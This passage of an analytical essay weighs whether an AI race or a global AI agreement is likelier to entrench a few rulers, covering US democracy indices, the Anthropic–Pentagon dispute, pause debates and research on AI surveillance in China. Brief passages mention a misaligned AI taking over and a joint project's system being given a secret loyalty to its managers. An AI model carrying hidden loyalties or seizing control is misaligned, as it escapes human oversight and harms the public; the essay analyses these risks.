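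The largest part of the fall was in Congress's power to check the president, which dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest score in over 100 years. The experts' rating of executive oversight fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means they now consider Congress unlikely to investigate illegal conduct by the executive. The score for the courts fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The fall in oversight should matter more than the overall rank to a foreign government considering an AI agreement. The argument for trusting a democracy depends heavily on institutions that would expose a secret project, and Congress is one of the few that could demand to see classified records.

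Freedom House reports a smaller change. It still rates the United States as Free, with full marks for the fairness of its presidential and congressional elections and for the opposition's chance of winning power, but only two points out of four for whether elected representatives determine policy. According to Freedom House, no other country rated Free had a larger fall in 2025. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reports that the American score was the lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002. The same events lowered the American score by 24% on V-Dem's index and by under 4% on Freedom House's, probably because V-Dem's gives much more weight to limits on the executive.

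Both ratings depend on judgement. Freedom House has outside analysts propose scores, which advisers and regional specialists then review until everyone agrees. Experts may read the same newspapers and share the same political sympathies, so they could all make the same mistake. The Pew Research Center reports that three evaluations show American democracy weakening, with notable declines in 2025. Their agreement is useful evidence, but it would be stronger if the three used entirely different kinds of information.

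In a commentary printed in the V-Dem report, four of the project's five principal investigators defend the data but object to "inflated language" and too little attention to uncertainty. They also consider the cutoffs between regime types arbitrary, which makes the United States' loss of the "liberal democracy" label less informative than its score. But they do not dispute the American decline, which they call the largest in a single year in the country's history. The American score fell by 0.18, far more than its statistical uncertainty of about 0.05 either way.

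The scores are already somewhat out of date. V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in election years, so its 2025 figures rely on the 2024 vote. The next edition will include the November 2026 midterms.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its AI models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

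Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to recount what happened next. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and officials then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

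There is a reasonable democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. A military also has to know that its suppliers' software will work. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this second point, writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

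Anthropic replies that "lawful" may not be enough protection. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei accepts that the US constitution already forbids mass surveillance, but thinks AI could create situations that existing law does not cover. He has suggested new legislation or even a constitutional amendment. In practice, the executive's own lawyers also decide what is lawful until a court disagrees, and a court may never hear about a secret programme.

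However, Anthropic is not a neutral guardian. The Decoder notes that the Pentagon gets access to Claude partly through Palantir, whose software also helps US immigration officers find migrants. The Pentagon's demand to be allowed every lawful use of Claude also does not prove that it planned to spy on Americans.

Two courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic because the Pentagon used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that it had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

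On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Five weeks later, Morse thought the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

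This dispute supports part of the warning about democracies. The executive branch used a power designed for untrustworthy suppliers against Anthropic, an American company that would not drop its limits on surveillance and weapons, and an appeals court let it do so. If that ruling stands, other AI companies will be more hesitant to refuse similar demands. But the Pentagon only excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work and did not take control of the company or its models. Anthropic was also able to refuse publicly, sue, and win one of its two cases. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to challenge the People's Liberation Army in this way.

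### What still constrains an American president

American elections are hard for one person to control because the states run them. In March 2025 Trump ordered that voters prove their citizenship and that federal officials oversee how states count votes. According to Freedom House, a federal court permanently blocked the order that October, and the government appealed. When the Justice Department asked nearly every state for its voter lists, 24 refused and the department sued them. At the end of 2025 the opposition held 24 of the 50 governorships. Presidents are also limited to two terms, while Xi has no term limit.

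The courts have been less reliable. Opponents of the administration filed hundreds of lawsuits in 2025 and won many of them, but the Supreme Court often let the disputed policies continue until a final ruling. Such delays would matter more if AI were advancing quickly. More than eight months after Hegseth's decision, Anthropic was still waiting to learn whether the full appeals court would hear its case. If AI produced a century of technological progress in ten years, as some researchers forecast, eight months would bring almost seven years' worth. By the time a court ruled against a president, that president's position might be much stronger.

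Competition between AI companies gives a democracy only partial protection. As long as several companies have similar models, no single chief executive can offer a president a monopoly on the best AI, and staff at one company can reveal a plan that staff at another would hide. But if one company refuses a president, the president can go to its competitors. Competition therefore protects better against a company dominating the government than against the government finding a willing supplier.

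The public can also resist. About seven million people joined protests against Trump's "authoritarian" agenda on one day in October 2025, according to a count cited by Nord and colleagues. Voters are a less certain protection, since research cited by the Stimson Center finds that Americans often fail to punish anti-democratic politicians at the polls, even when they oppose what those politicians do. The Republican defeat in the midterms is some evidence that voters will punish such politicians, although they may have had other reasons for voting as they did.

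Most of this evidence counts against treating the United States and China as equally dangerous. The American score of 0.57 is closer to the 0.88 of Denmark, the top country, than to China's 0.04. Freedom House gives China a negative score for political rights. Even Hungary, after 15 years of backsliding, scored 0.32 at the end of 2025, eight times China's score. The United States could become much less democratic and still have more limits on its leader than China does. V-Dem's principal investigators also warn against projecting recent trends into the future, so one very bad year does not show where the country will end up.

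Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States remained a liberal democracy. They disagree with Aschenbrenner and Amodei about whether it would remain one after winning an AI race. Many of the limits on government power that held in 2025 would be weaker if AI had replaced the officials who carried out court orders.

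The difference in degree is therefore a strong reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a much weaker reason to prefer an American lead to an agreement under which neither country gains the power to dominate the other. Suppose the chance that a dominant government would permanently abuse its power is 15% for the United States and 80% for China (these numbers are also invented). The United States would be the better choice of the two, but 15% is still a large risk to accept if a workable agreement could avoid giving either government that power.

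## The case that a global agreement could itself entrench a few rulers

An agreement that kept both the United States and China from dominating the world would have to give somebody the power to enforce it. The enforcers would know the location of every large cluster of AI chips. They could enter the buildings that housed the chips, question researchers, and call for sanctions or force against anyone who trained a forbidden model. Critics of a global ban worry that a few rulers would end up using those powers for their own benefit.

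Rulers could capture the world authority that enforces the agreement. Governments could merge their AI projects into one that a few people control. Or the leaders of the strongest states could use the agreement to protect each other's rule, even without a world authority.

### The 2023 debate about a pause and tyranny

In 2023 the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate on whether to pause AI. Blogger Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, *Pause For Thought*, describes what participants thought a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban the most powerful new models, such as any trained with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4. They would monitor chips at home and block chip exports to countries that didn't join the pause.

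In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed pausing AI development. Belrose doubted that governments would agree to a global pause, and argued that if they did, "the global government needed to enforce such a ban" would make permanent tyranny much more likely. The essay has only a paragraph on this, but the argument continued in the comments.

Belrose put the chance of tyranny at "ballpark 30-40%" if international regulation succeeded in stopping dangerous models. Because Belrose thought the existential risk from a technical failure to align AI was only 1–2%, Belrose ranked tyranny as the largest effect of an enforced global pause, followed by a sudden jump in AI capabilities after the pause and then a possible benefit to alignment research.

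David Manheim, who wanted governments to regulate frontier models and prepare for a global moratorium, objected that "working" could mean either a new world body with military powers that stopped chip production or an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several countries. Belrose answered that the estimate allowed for an ordinary treaty, but that a pause would very likely need global governance to work, and that most of the danger came from that governance.

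Belrose's 30–40% estimate is therefore mainly a guess about world government. Suppose that four in five pauses that worked would need a world government, and that the rest would need only an ordinary treaty, with a 5% risk of tyranny (both numbers are invented). An average risk of 35% would then imply a risk of about 43% under a world government, more than eight times the risk under a treaty. How strongly the estimate counts against a proposal thus depends on whether the proposal is closer to a world government or to an ordinary treaty.

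Manheim also pointed out that no arms treaty had yet led to global tyranny. That is fair evidence about ordinary treaties, but no past treaty was meant to stop a technology that so many governments and companies want.

### Capturing a world authority

How much power the enforcers need depends partly on how long the limits must last. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett distinguished moratoriums that governments soon lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, from those that became indefinite bans. He expected an indefinite AI pause either to collapse or to need increasingly harsh international pressure.

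The pressure might grow as training requires less compute. The MIRI draft treaty sets a limit of 16 undeclared H100 chips, but if the compute needed for training keeps falling threefold a year, that limit would have to drop to about 0.6 of one chip after three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this trend continued, but they do not want anyone to monitor them. Their proposed research ban would keep inspectors out of people's homes but require monitoring researchers.

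Alexander thought worrying about a world dictatorship was "silly". In the Astral Codex Ten summary, he argued that the usual problem with global treaties is that governments do not sign them or that the treaties do not work. People who dislike AI might support a ban until it interfered with their laptops or gaming computers. He also doubted that a lasting restriction needs a police state, since California has blocked most new housing without one.

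This is a good reply to the fear that a pause would grow into a world government by accident, but it is weaker for countries where the public has no say. Chinese citizens could not vote out a government that let inspectors search their homes, as Americans could, and their government might welcome a treaty that obliged it to carry out such searches.

A few rulers could capture a global agreement even without a world government. The MIRI draft would rely on member states' forces rather than create a world army. Its Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to approve each change. But if both countries came to be ruled by leaders without domestic checks, those two people could rewrite the rules for everyone else.

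Two such rulers could turn the agreement to a new purpose without announcing it. For instance, the draft forbids research that could undermine verification, and they could interpret that ban to include encryption tools that dissidents use. Police in each member state would then enforce it. A small country that objected might lose its supply of AI chips.

Authoritarian governments have misused Interpol without controlling it. Russia and China, among others, have used its wanted notices, which are meant to help police trace criminals, to pursue critics abroad. An AI inspectorate that kept files on thousands of researchers would be much more powerful than Interpol and would offer similar opportunities for misuse.

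Scher and colleagues suggest limiting such abuse by having several countries share control, defining officials' powers narrowly and being open about how they are used. Narrow powers are probably the best protection against capture. If inspectors could only count chips, check how their owners used them and report the results, a ruler who captured the inspectorate could do harm by lying about violations and stealing some secrets, but could not use it to govern the world.

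An inspectorate that can only report leaves the response to governments, and nobody can easily punish the two most powerful ones. A stronger authority might deter them better, but rulers would also gain more by capturing it.

### Whether the present course is more dangerous

Scher and colleagues concede that rulers could misuse several parts of their plan, including centralised data centres, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers, but they think the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". They estimate that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. A halt would give governments time to set up better institutions before anyone had that power.

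They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities, controls technology exports and restricts what scientists can publish about nuclear research, so enforcing the agreement would extend existing powers more than create new ones. This is less reassuring to people who think those powers are already too broad.

The comparison also fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. Ten people can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys them, and Scher and colleagues do not expect developers to learn how to ensure that in time. The more they doubt that alignment will succeed, the less they should expect the race to end in a human dictatorship, because a misaligned AI would take over first. Their case for a halt therefore rests mainly on the risk of losing control of AI. Reducing the risk of tyranny is a further benefit that matters most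 to people who are more hopeful about alignment.

Belrose's calculation compares the risk of tyranny under a pause with the risk of misaligned AI without one, but it should also include the risk of tyranny without a pause. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an analysis published by Forethought, Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and stays under human control.

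If the chance of losing control is 1.5%, in line with Belrose's estimate, the combined risk without a pause is about 24% (1.5% plus 23% of the remaining 98.5%). If it is 10%, the figure that Scher and colleagues report from many experts, the combined risk is about 31%, which is already within Belrose's range for a working pause. This calculation is very rough, because both authors gave personal judgements and Belrose did not say how few rulers would count as a tyranny. But it shows that a large risk of tyranny under a pause is a reason to reject the pause only if it exceeds the combined risk without one.

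### Merging AI projects into one

Some researchers would end the race by having the leading countries or companies develop advanced AI together. A joint project could proceed more slowly, put the best safety researchers in one place and give inspectors fewer sites to watch. Scher and colleagues prefer a halt over a joint project, but they do not rule one out for later. They list "the creation of a globally-monitored AI development project" among the conditions that might allow governments to lift the limits.

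Merging frontier AI developers into a single world project would remove the protection that close rivals now provide. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all stayed within a few months of each other, and warns that a company far ahead of the rest could gain unprecedented power. If the managers of a single world project gave its system a secret loyalty to themselves, no other developer would have a comparable system to detect or resist it.

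Torges argues that a company would struggle to take over the world because its home government would probably notice a dangerous rise in its power and is strong enough to step in. But in a merged project, the governments would be partners. Officials who noticed something wrong might have to accuse their own colleagues, and the countries best able to intervene from outside would already be part of the project.

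But separate projects can be riskier than a single one. Suppose there are four, and each has a 10% chance of being captured by a small group that wants to seize power (invented numbers again). If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one project is captured is about 34%, and the chance that all four are is one in 10,000. Merging them into one project with a 10% risk would be much safer if a single captured project could defeat the world before the others reacted, but much more dangerous if the other three could contain it.

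Whether one project is better than several rival ones probably depends on how far AI has advanced. While no leading project has a decisive advantage, rivals can restrain each other. Once AI research speeds up enough for a lead of a few months to be decisive, that restraint is much weaker, and one well-guarded project might be better than four hurried ones. Governments would have to judge when that point had come, with advice from the people who would run the single project.

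Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, thought centralised power was the greatest danger from AI. According to the Astral Codex Ten summary, he argued that AI would let people turn money and political power into intelligence more efficiently. He opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few large companies that seemed safer, and preferred rules that helped small developers catch up. His approach would make it harder for any one actor to take over, but would also give inspectors many more developers to watch.

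A smaller version of the dispute is going on now. In *Against SURA*, Alexander's (2026) first choice is a global pause lasting decades. His backup is for the most safety-minded leading companies to pause together for as long as their lead allows, use the time for alignment research, and release superintelligence just before less careful rivals do. He argues that if nobody can stop the race, that lead is the only time available for the research.

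Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this backup plan works much like an open bid for national dominance. In both, a small group that believes it is good rushes to build dangerous AI before worse people can. Buterin claims only medium confidence. The objection applies equally to a joint project of governments, because their good intentions would be no easier to guarantee over several decades.

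Limits on AI are the best protection against this danger while they last. If nobody may train a frontier model, there is no project to merge and no superintelligence for its managers to command. That protection ends when governments lift the limits and begin to build. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders could require a solution to the concentration of power before then, but the same leaders would decide whether they had found one.

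### A bargain between the leaders of the strongest states

Torges describes a route to concentrated power that Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups did not cover, in which the leaders of the most powerful states make a deal with each other. Such a deal counts only if the whole coalition has fewer than about 25 members, including the leaders' close associates, so two leaders with ten associates each would qualify. The coalition must also be able to choose the long-run direction of civilisation without anyone being able to remove the group from power.

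In most routes on Torges's list, somebody takes control of a country, and the country then gains a decisive strategic advantage over the others, which Torges thinks is about 70% likely. The leaders' deal does not need this second step, presumably because leaders who already control the strongest states between them do not have to defeat each other. Even so, Torges considers the deal less likely than either an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI or an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company.

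An AI treaty could make such a deal easier to strike and to hide. For example, an American president no longer constrained by the courts and a Chinese leader with no term limit could agree to bar private companies and other countries from building frontier models, while keeping their own governments' existing models for police and security services. In a secret annex, they could promise not to fund each other's opponents and to share intelligence about coup plots. They would also send whistleblowers home, whereas the MIRI draft would offer them asylum to encourage them to come forward.

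Inspectors could find both countries in full compliance, and many outsiders would be grateful that two rivals had finally agreed to restrain a dangerous technology. But each ruler would no longer have a foreign enemy who might help to overthrow them.

Rulers have made similar pacts. The monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia formed the Holy Alliance in 1815 and later agreed to use force against revolutions. In 1849 a Russian army helped Austria crush a revolt in Hungary. Five years later, Austria sided with Russia's enemies during the Crimean War. The pact helped its members keep their thrones for a time, but it broke down when their interests seriously conflicted.

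Some commentators fear that today's leaders might divide the world between them. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* (2026) warns middle powers of collusion between Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. Cook's *How Trump, Xi and Putin want to divide up the world map* (2026) reports that people were calling the three leaders' November summit in Shenzhen "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference that prepared the division of Europe. But expectations of a concrete agreement were low, and an understanding about spheres of influence is much less than a promise to keep each other in office.

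Rulers may have a growing motive to use a global agreement to stay in power. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *The Trump-Xi Summit* describes a "leader for life" pattern, familiar from Zimbabwe and Syria, as now emerging in the world's most powerful states. But an American president still has to leave office after two terms, and the opposition has just won the midterms. Trump cannot promise Xi anything that binds the next president. A lasting bargain would require an American leader who had already escaped democratic limits, so it would more likely follow the loss of American democracy than cause it.

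Such rulers would also probably struggle to trust each other in a permanent pact, since a leader who has broken promises at home could break them abroad too. In *The Personalist Global Order*, Gunitsky and Sinanoglu (2026) expect three nuclear-armed leaders who hear no dissent to take gambles that would make the world more volatile than it was in the Cold War.

Distrust can hold a pact together, though, if it has three members. Suppose their strengths are 5, 4 and 3, and a stronger side can always eliminate a weaker one. The two weaker rulers could remove the strongest with their combined strength of 7, but the ruler with 4 would then eliminate the ruler with 3. The weaker partner in any other pair would also be eliminated afterwards. So no two rulers plot together, and all three stay in power without liking or trusting each other.

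If the pact had only two members, with strengths of 5 and 4, the stronger would remove the weaker at once unless something else, such as nuclear weapons, prevented it. The three-way pact also fails if one member becomes stronger than the other two combined. Each ruler would therefore want to know that nobody was secretly building better AI. Inspections under an AI treaty would provide that assurance, and they could reassure two or three dictators as well as they could two nations.

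This is why a narrow inspectorate would not prevent the leaders' bargain. The rulers would rely on their own police, and an honest report on chips would help them. The treaty would need only two or three signatures, from people who would personally gain, so Alexander's point that treaties tend to fail for lack of signatures offers little reassurance. Leaders could also collude on the present course, without any AI treaty, but the treaty would give them a respectable reason to shut down every rival developer.

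Limits on AI are a better reply if they come early. Rulers who could not automate their armies would still depend on soldiers and officials, and would still grow old, so their pact might last no longer than the Holy Alliance. But the MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, so a limit protects only against AI that nobody has built yet. If governments waited to sign until AI could run a police force, each ruler could keep that system and forbid everyone else to build a better one.

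## Evidence on whether AI strengthens authoritarian rule

The positions described so far all assume that AI can strengthen a ruler's hold on power. If the effect is small, a pact between rulers would matter much less. Economists and political scientists have begun to measure it, mostly in China, where official purchasing records make police use of AI unusually easy to track.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

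Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested in *AI-tocracy* whether Chinese police buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether the technology prevents further unrest. They used news reports to count 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 that public security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

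Police bought more AI and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Prefectures, the level of government below provinces, averaged 2.4 incidents of unrest per quarter, with a standard deviation of about 18. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police AI purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract.

This pattern alone does not show that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but has no obvious direct effect on what police buy. For example, when people were protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm could change the chance of a protest in a given city. A statistical procedure chose the most useful predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Weather-linked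 unrest led to a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the study compared the effect of weather that made unrest more likely across places where police had already bought different amounts of AI. One standard deviation more AI cut that effect by about a quarter, for example from eight extra incidents to six. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no difference.

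Police chose how much AI to buy, so places with more of it might have been calmer for some other reason. For example, well-run cities might both adopt new technology more readily and have fewer protests. But AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no such effect, which counts against that explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the margin of error around the main estimate runs from almost nothing to a reduction of about half.

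Repression also helped the companies. In the two years after winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 50%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. A likely reason is that the contracts gave companies access to government data, such as street video, to train their models on. These companies were also more likely to start exporting, although few did.

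This is evidence against the idea that autocracies will fall behind in AI because they stifle innovation. It applies less to chatbots and AI agents, which companies train mostly on text and code. Beraja and colleagues also caution that they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

### Surveillance, arrests and welfare

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) developed a theory that better information could make a dictator harsher, and tested it in China. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep the unhappy ones content, for example with welfare and public services, so that they do not join a protest. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, police can arrest them and the ruler can spend less on everyone else. This differs from selectorate theory, in which a ruler cuts public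 goods when he needs fewer supporters to stay in power, because in Xu's theory knowing whom to arrest is enough to allow the cuts.

The test used the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and railway stations, and monitored websites. About 40 prefectures had finished it by 2005. Counties in those prefectures then increased their spending on police, courts and prosecutors by 11.6% more than other counties did. The difference is 3.6% under another method, which accounts for past spending. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds on the effect.

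Counties with the finished system spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million yuan less on welfare, relative to other counties. Their welfare budgets still grew, but more slowly.

The next stage added street cameras, beginning with 660 pilot counties. The average county had 0.13 recorded political arrests a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, nearly doubling the number. The result held when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest. The arrest figures come from a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, which misses some cases.

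By 2017 the pilot counties were making no more political arrests than other counties. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to hide from surveillance. Surveillance would have largely succeeded in the first case but become less effective in the second.

Much of the Golden Shield was ordinary computing, and facial recognition came later. Xu's results therefore show how databases and cameras can help a government, but not how much AI adds.

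Digital surveillance may also cause less resentment than human informers. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. The results suggested that both kinds of surveillance discourage civic participation, but that digital surveillance does less damage to people's trust in one another and to the regime's legitimacy. This evidence is weaker than the arrest figures because students in an autocracy may be guarded in answering questions about the government.

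### Which governments buy surveillance AI

China also sells this technology abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. Compared with its sales of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports showed no such bias.

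Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Those that did tended to have less free and fair elections by the end of the period. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the AI caused this decline, because a government that wants more control might buy surveillance systems and harass the opposition at the same time. Such governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Elections also seem to have deteriorated in countries that bought American systems during unrest, although that result is less certain.

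One comparison comes close to measuring entrenchment. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, only one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. This evidence is suggestive at best, because if the six countries that became consolidated democracies had been distributed at random among the 44, there would still be about an 11% chance that one or none of them would be a heavy importer.

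### Six systems in six countries

Trade and arrest statistics reveal little about how officials come to misuse a particular system. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six systems from idea through purchase and testing to everyday use. They selected systems from different kinds of regime that credibly used AI, served surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and had enough public documentation in English.

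| System | Where | Purpose | What enabled abuse | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Weak oversight of private owners; police could give vague reasons for searches | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Identifying suspects | Patchy rules; wide discretion for police operators | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | More false accusations against foreign nationals | Closed |
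| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommending military targets | Loose criteria; a 10% error rate; hasty human checks | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Identifying security threats | Merged medical, location and other personal data; targeting of Uyghurs | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Police access to a civilian system; legal exemption for security agencies | Expanding |

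Sfera shows how a harmless-looking service can become a tool of repression. The Moscow authorities introduced it as a faster way to pay for the metro. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Some former protesters said police had arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place.

The Xinjiang platform shows that mass repression does not require especially sophisticated AI. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that simple rules determined whom the authorities detained. The platform's data included mosque donations and facial expressions.

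Sania and colleagues found the features that enable abuse in democracies as well as autocracies, though they had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. Officials merged databases, reused civilian records for policing and skipped the checks that were supposed to restrain them. The American case was unusual because control was scattered. Thousands of businesses, neighbourhood associations and police departments use Flock cameras, so nobody is clearly responsible for misuse and no single official can shut the network down.

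Six cases cannot show how common such abuse is or whether AI made any of these governments more authoritarian, because Sania and colleagues did not compare them with similar places that lacked the systems. They required public documents in English, which probably favoured systems that journalists had already exposed. They also searched only for features that help authoritarian practices and left protective features for later research, so they would have found something worrying almost anywhere.

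The fate of these systems suggests that the type of regime still matters. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, published the results and closed it after finding that it performed worse than the existing process. Neither Moscow nor Xinjiang did anything comparable. But the use of Flock and the British police vans is still expanding, so democratic government has not reliably restrained such systems.

### How AI could mislead a ruler

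AI might also weaken autocracies by misinforming their leaders. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that it can reinforce a regime's own ideology and fantasies at the expense of an accurate picture of the world. They expect authoritarian societies to suffer "an AI-fueled spiral of delusion" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

Democratic leaders learn from elections, newspapers and open complaints whether a policy has failed. Dictators get much less of this information, so software that estimates public opinion from messages and camera footage appeals to them. But frightened people hide what they think, and a government that trained a model on their messages would wrongly conclude that they were content. The ruler might then extend an unpopular policy, people would become more careful, and the next round of data would show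 even less discontent. Without a free press or honest elections to reveal the mistake, this could continue for years.

Xu accepts part of this argument. Arresting people based on surveillance could make others hide their views, which would leave the government with worse information in the long run. Xu expects governments to limit this problem by concealing much of their repression.

Farrell and colleagues make a plausible case about what could happen, but they do not measure how often it does. A government that misjudges public opinion can still know who attended a protest, because people find it harder to disguise their faces and movements than their opinions. A deluded ruler is also not necessarily weak. Farrell and colleagues warn in their subtitle that AI "makes dictators more dangerous", and a leader with a false picture of the world might take risks abroad that a better-informed one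 would avoid.

Prediction errors cause problems for police even when nobody has falsified the data. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that police have to decide how suspicious someone must look before they act. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a city of ten million people has 1,000 protest organisers. A low threshold that catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. A higher threshold might flag only 5,000 innocent people but catch 500 organisers and miss the other 500.

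According to the article, governments repeatedly tighten their controls and then suddenly loosen them, as China has done. Tight controls produce false alarms that provoke a backlash, while loose controls miss real threats. More accurate AI would reduce both kinds of error, so this argument applies better to present systems than to future ones. Xinjiang also shows that a government may tolerate many false alarms when they fall on a minority with no political power.

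Surveillance can even encourage people to protest. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* uses a mathematical model in which citizens are frightened because they expect a well-informed government to repress more. But if they also have access to public information, the surveillance can give them an opportunity to coordinate. Rulers may also worry about their reputation, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* presents this and their worry about protests as limits on how far they can take digital repression.

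Chatbots could create another difficulty for censors. A censor can delete a web page, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and users can ask about a banned subject in many indirect ways. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to discuss what its developer had blocked. But a few determined users will make little difference if most people use an approved chatbot and never try to get around its limits.

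The evidence that AI strengthens control is firmer than the evidence that it misleads rulers, because researchers have directly observed purchases, protests and arrests, though only over short periods. A government could have fewer protests next quarter and still be accumulating mistakes that cause a crisis ten years later.

### Whether fears for democracy are overblown

McBride and Thierer (2025) are more optimistic. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published by Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, they say recent research shows that concerns about AI's effect on democracy are "overblown". They add that AI is speeding up science, improving health care, helping governments work better and giving the United States military advantages over authoritarian adversaries.

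They give the claim about democracy only one sentence and do not describe the research behind it, but the export data offer some support for it. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when they had unrest, and Beraja and colleagues found no decline in election quality in those that bought it. The technology may do little political damage where courts and opposition parties are strong. This is less reassuring for a democracy that is already backsliding, since election quality did decline among weak democracies and autocracies.

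McBride and Thierer argue against the fear that AI will undermine healthy democracies, but not against the fear of authoritarian AI. They call illiberal states the most prominent threat to human rights and global security, and predict that AI safety agreements "will never bind" them. They also think that checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which neither companies nor governments are likely to grant. They conclude that the United States should keep talking to other countries but refuse binding limits on its AI industry.

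### Why better policing is still far from rule without people

Current systems help police find, deter and arrest opponents. There is less evidence on censorship. The Golden Shield included tools for finding sensitive posts and disrupting websites, but Xu did not measure their effect separately. The stronger claim that a ruler could govern without the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials needs a different kind of evidence.

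In all these systems, people still do most of the work. If someone on a police blacklist books a train ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the Golden Shield alerts the local police, but the alert has no effect unless they send officers to stop the journey.

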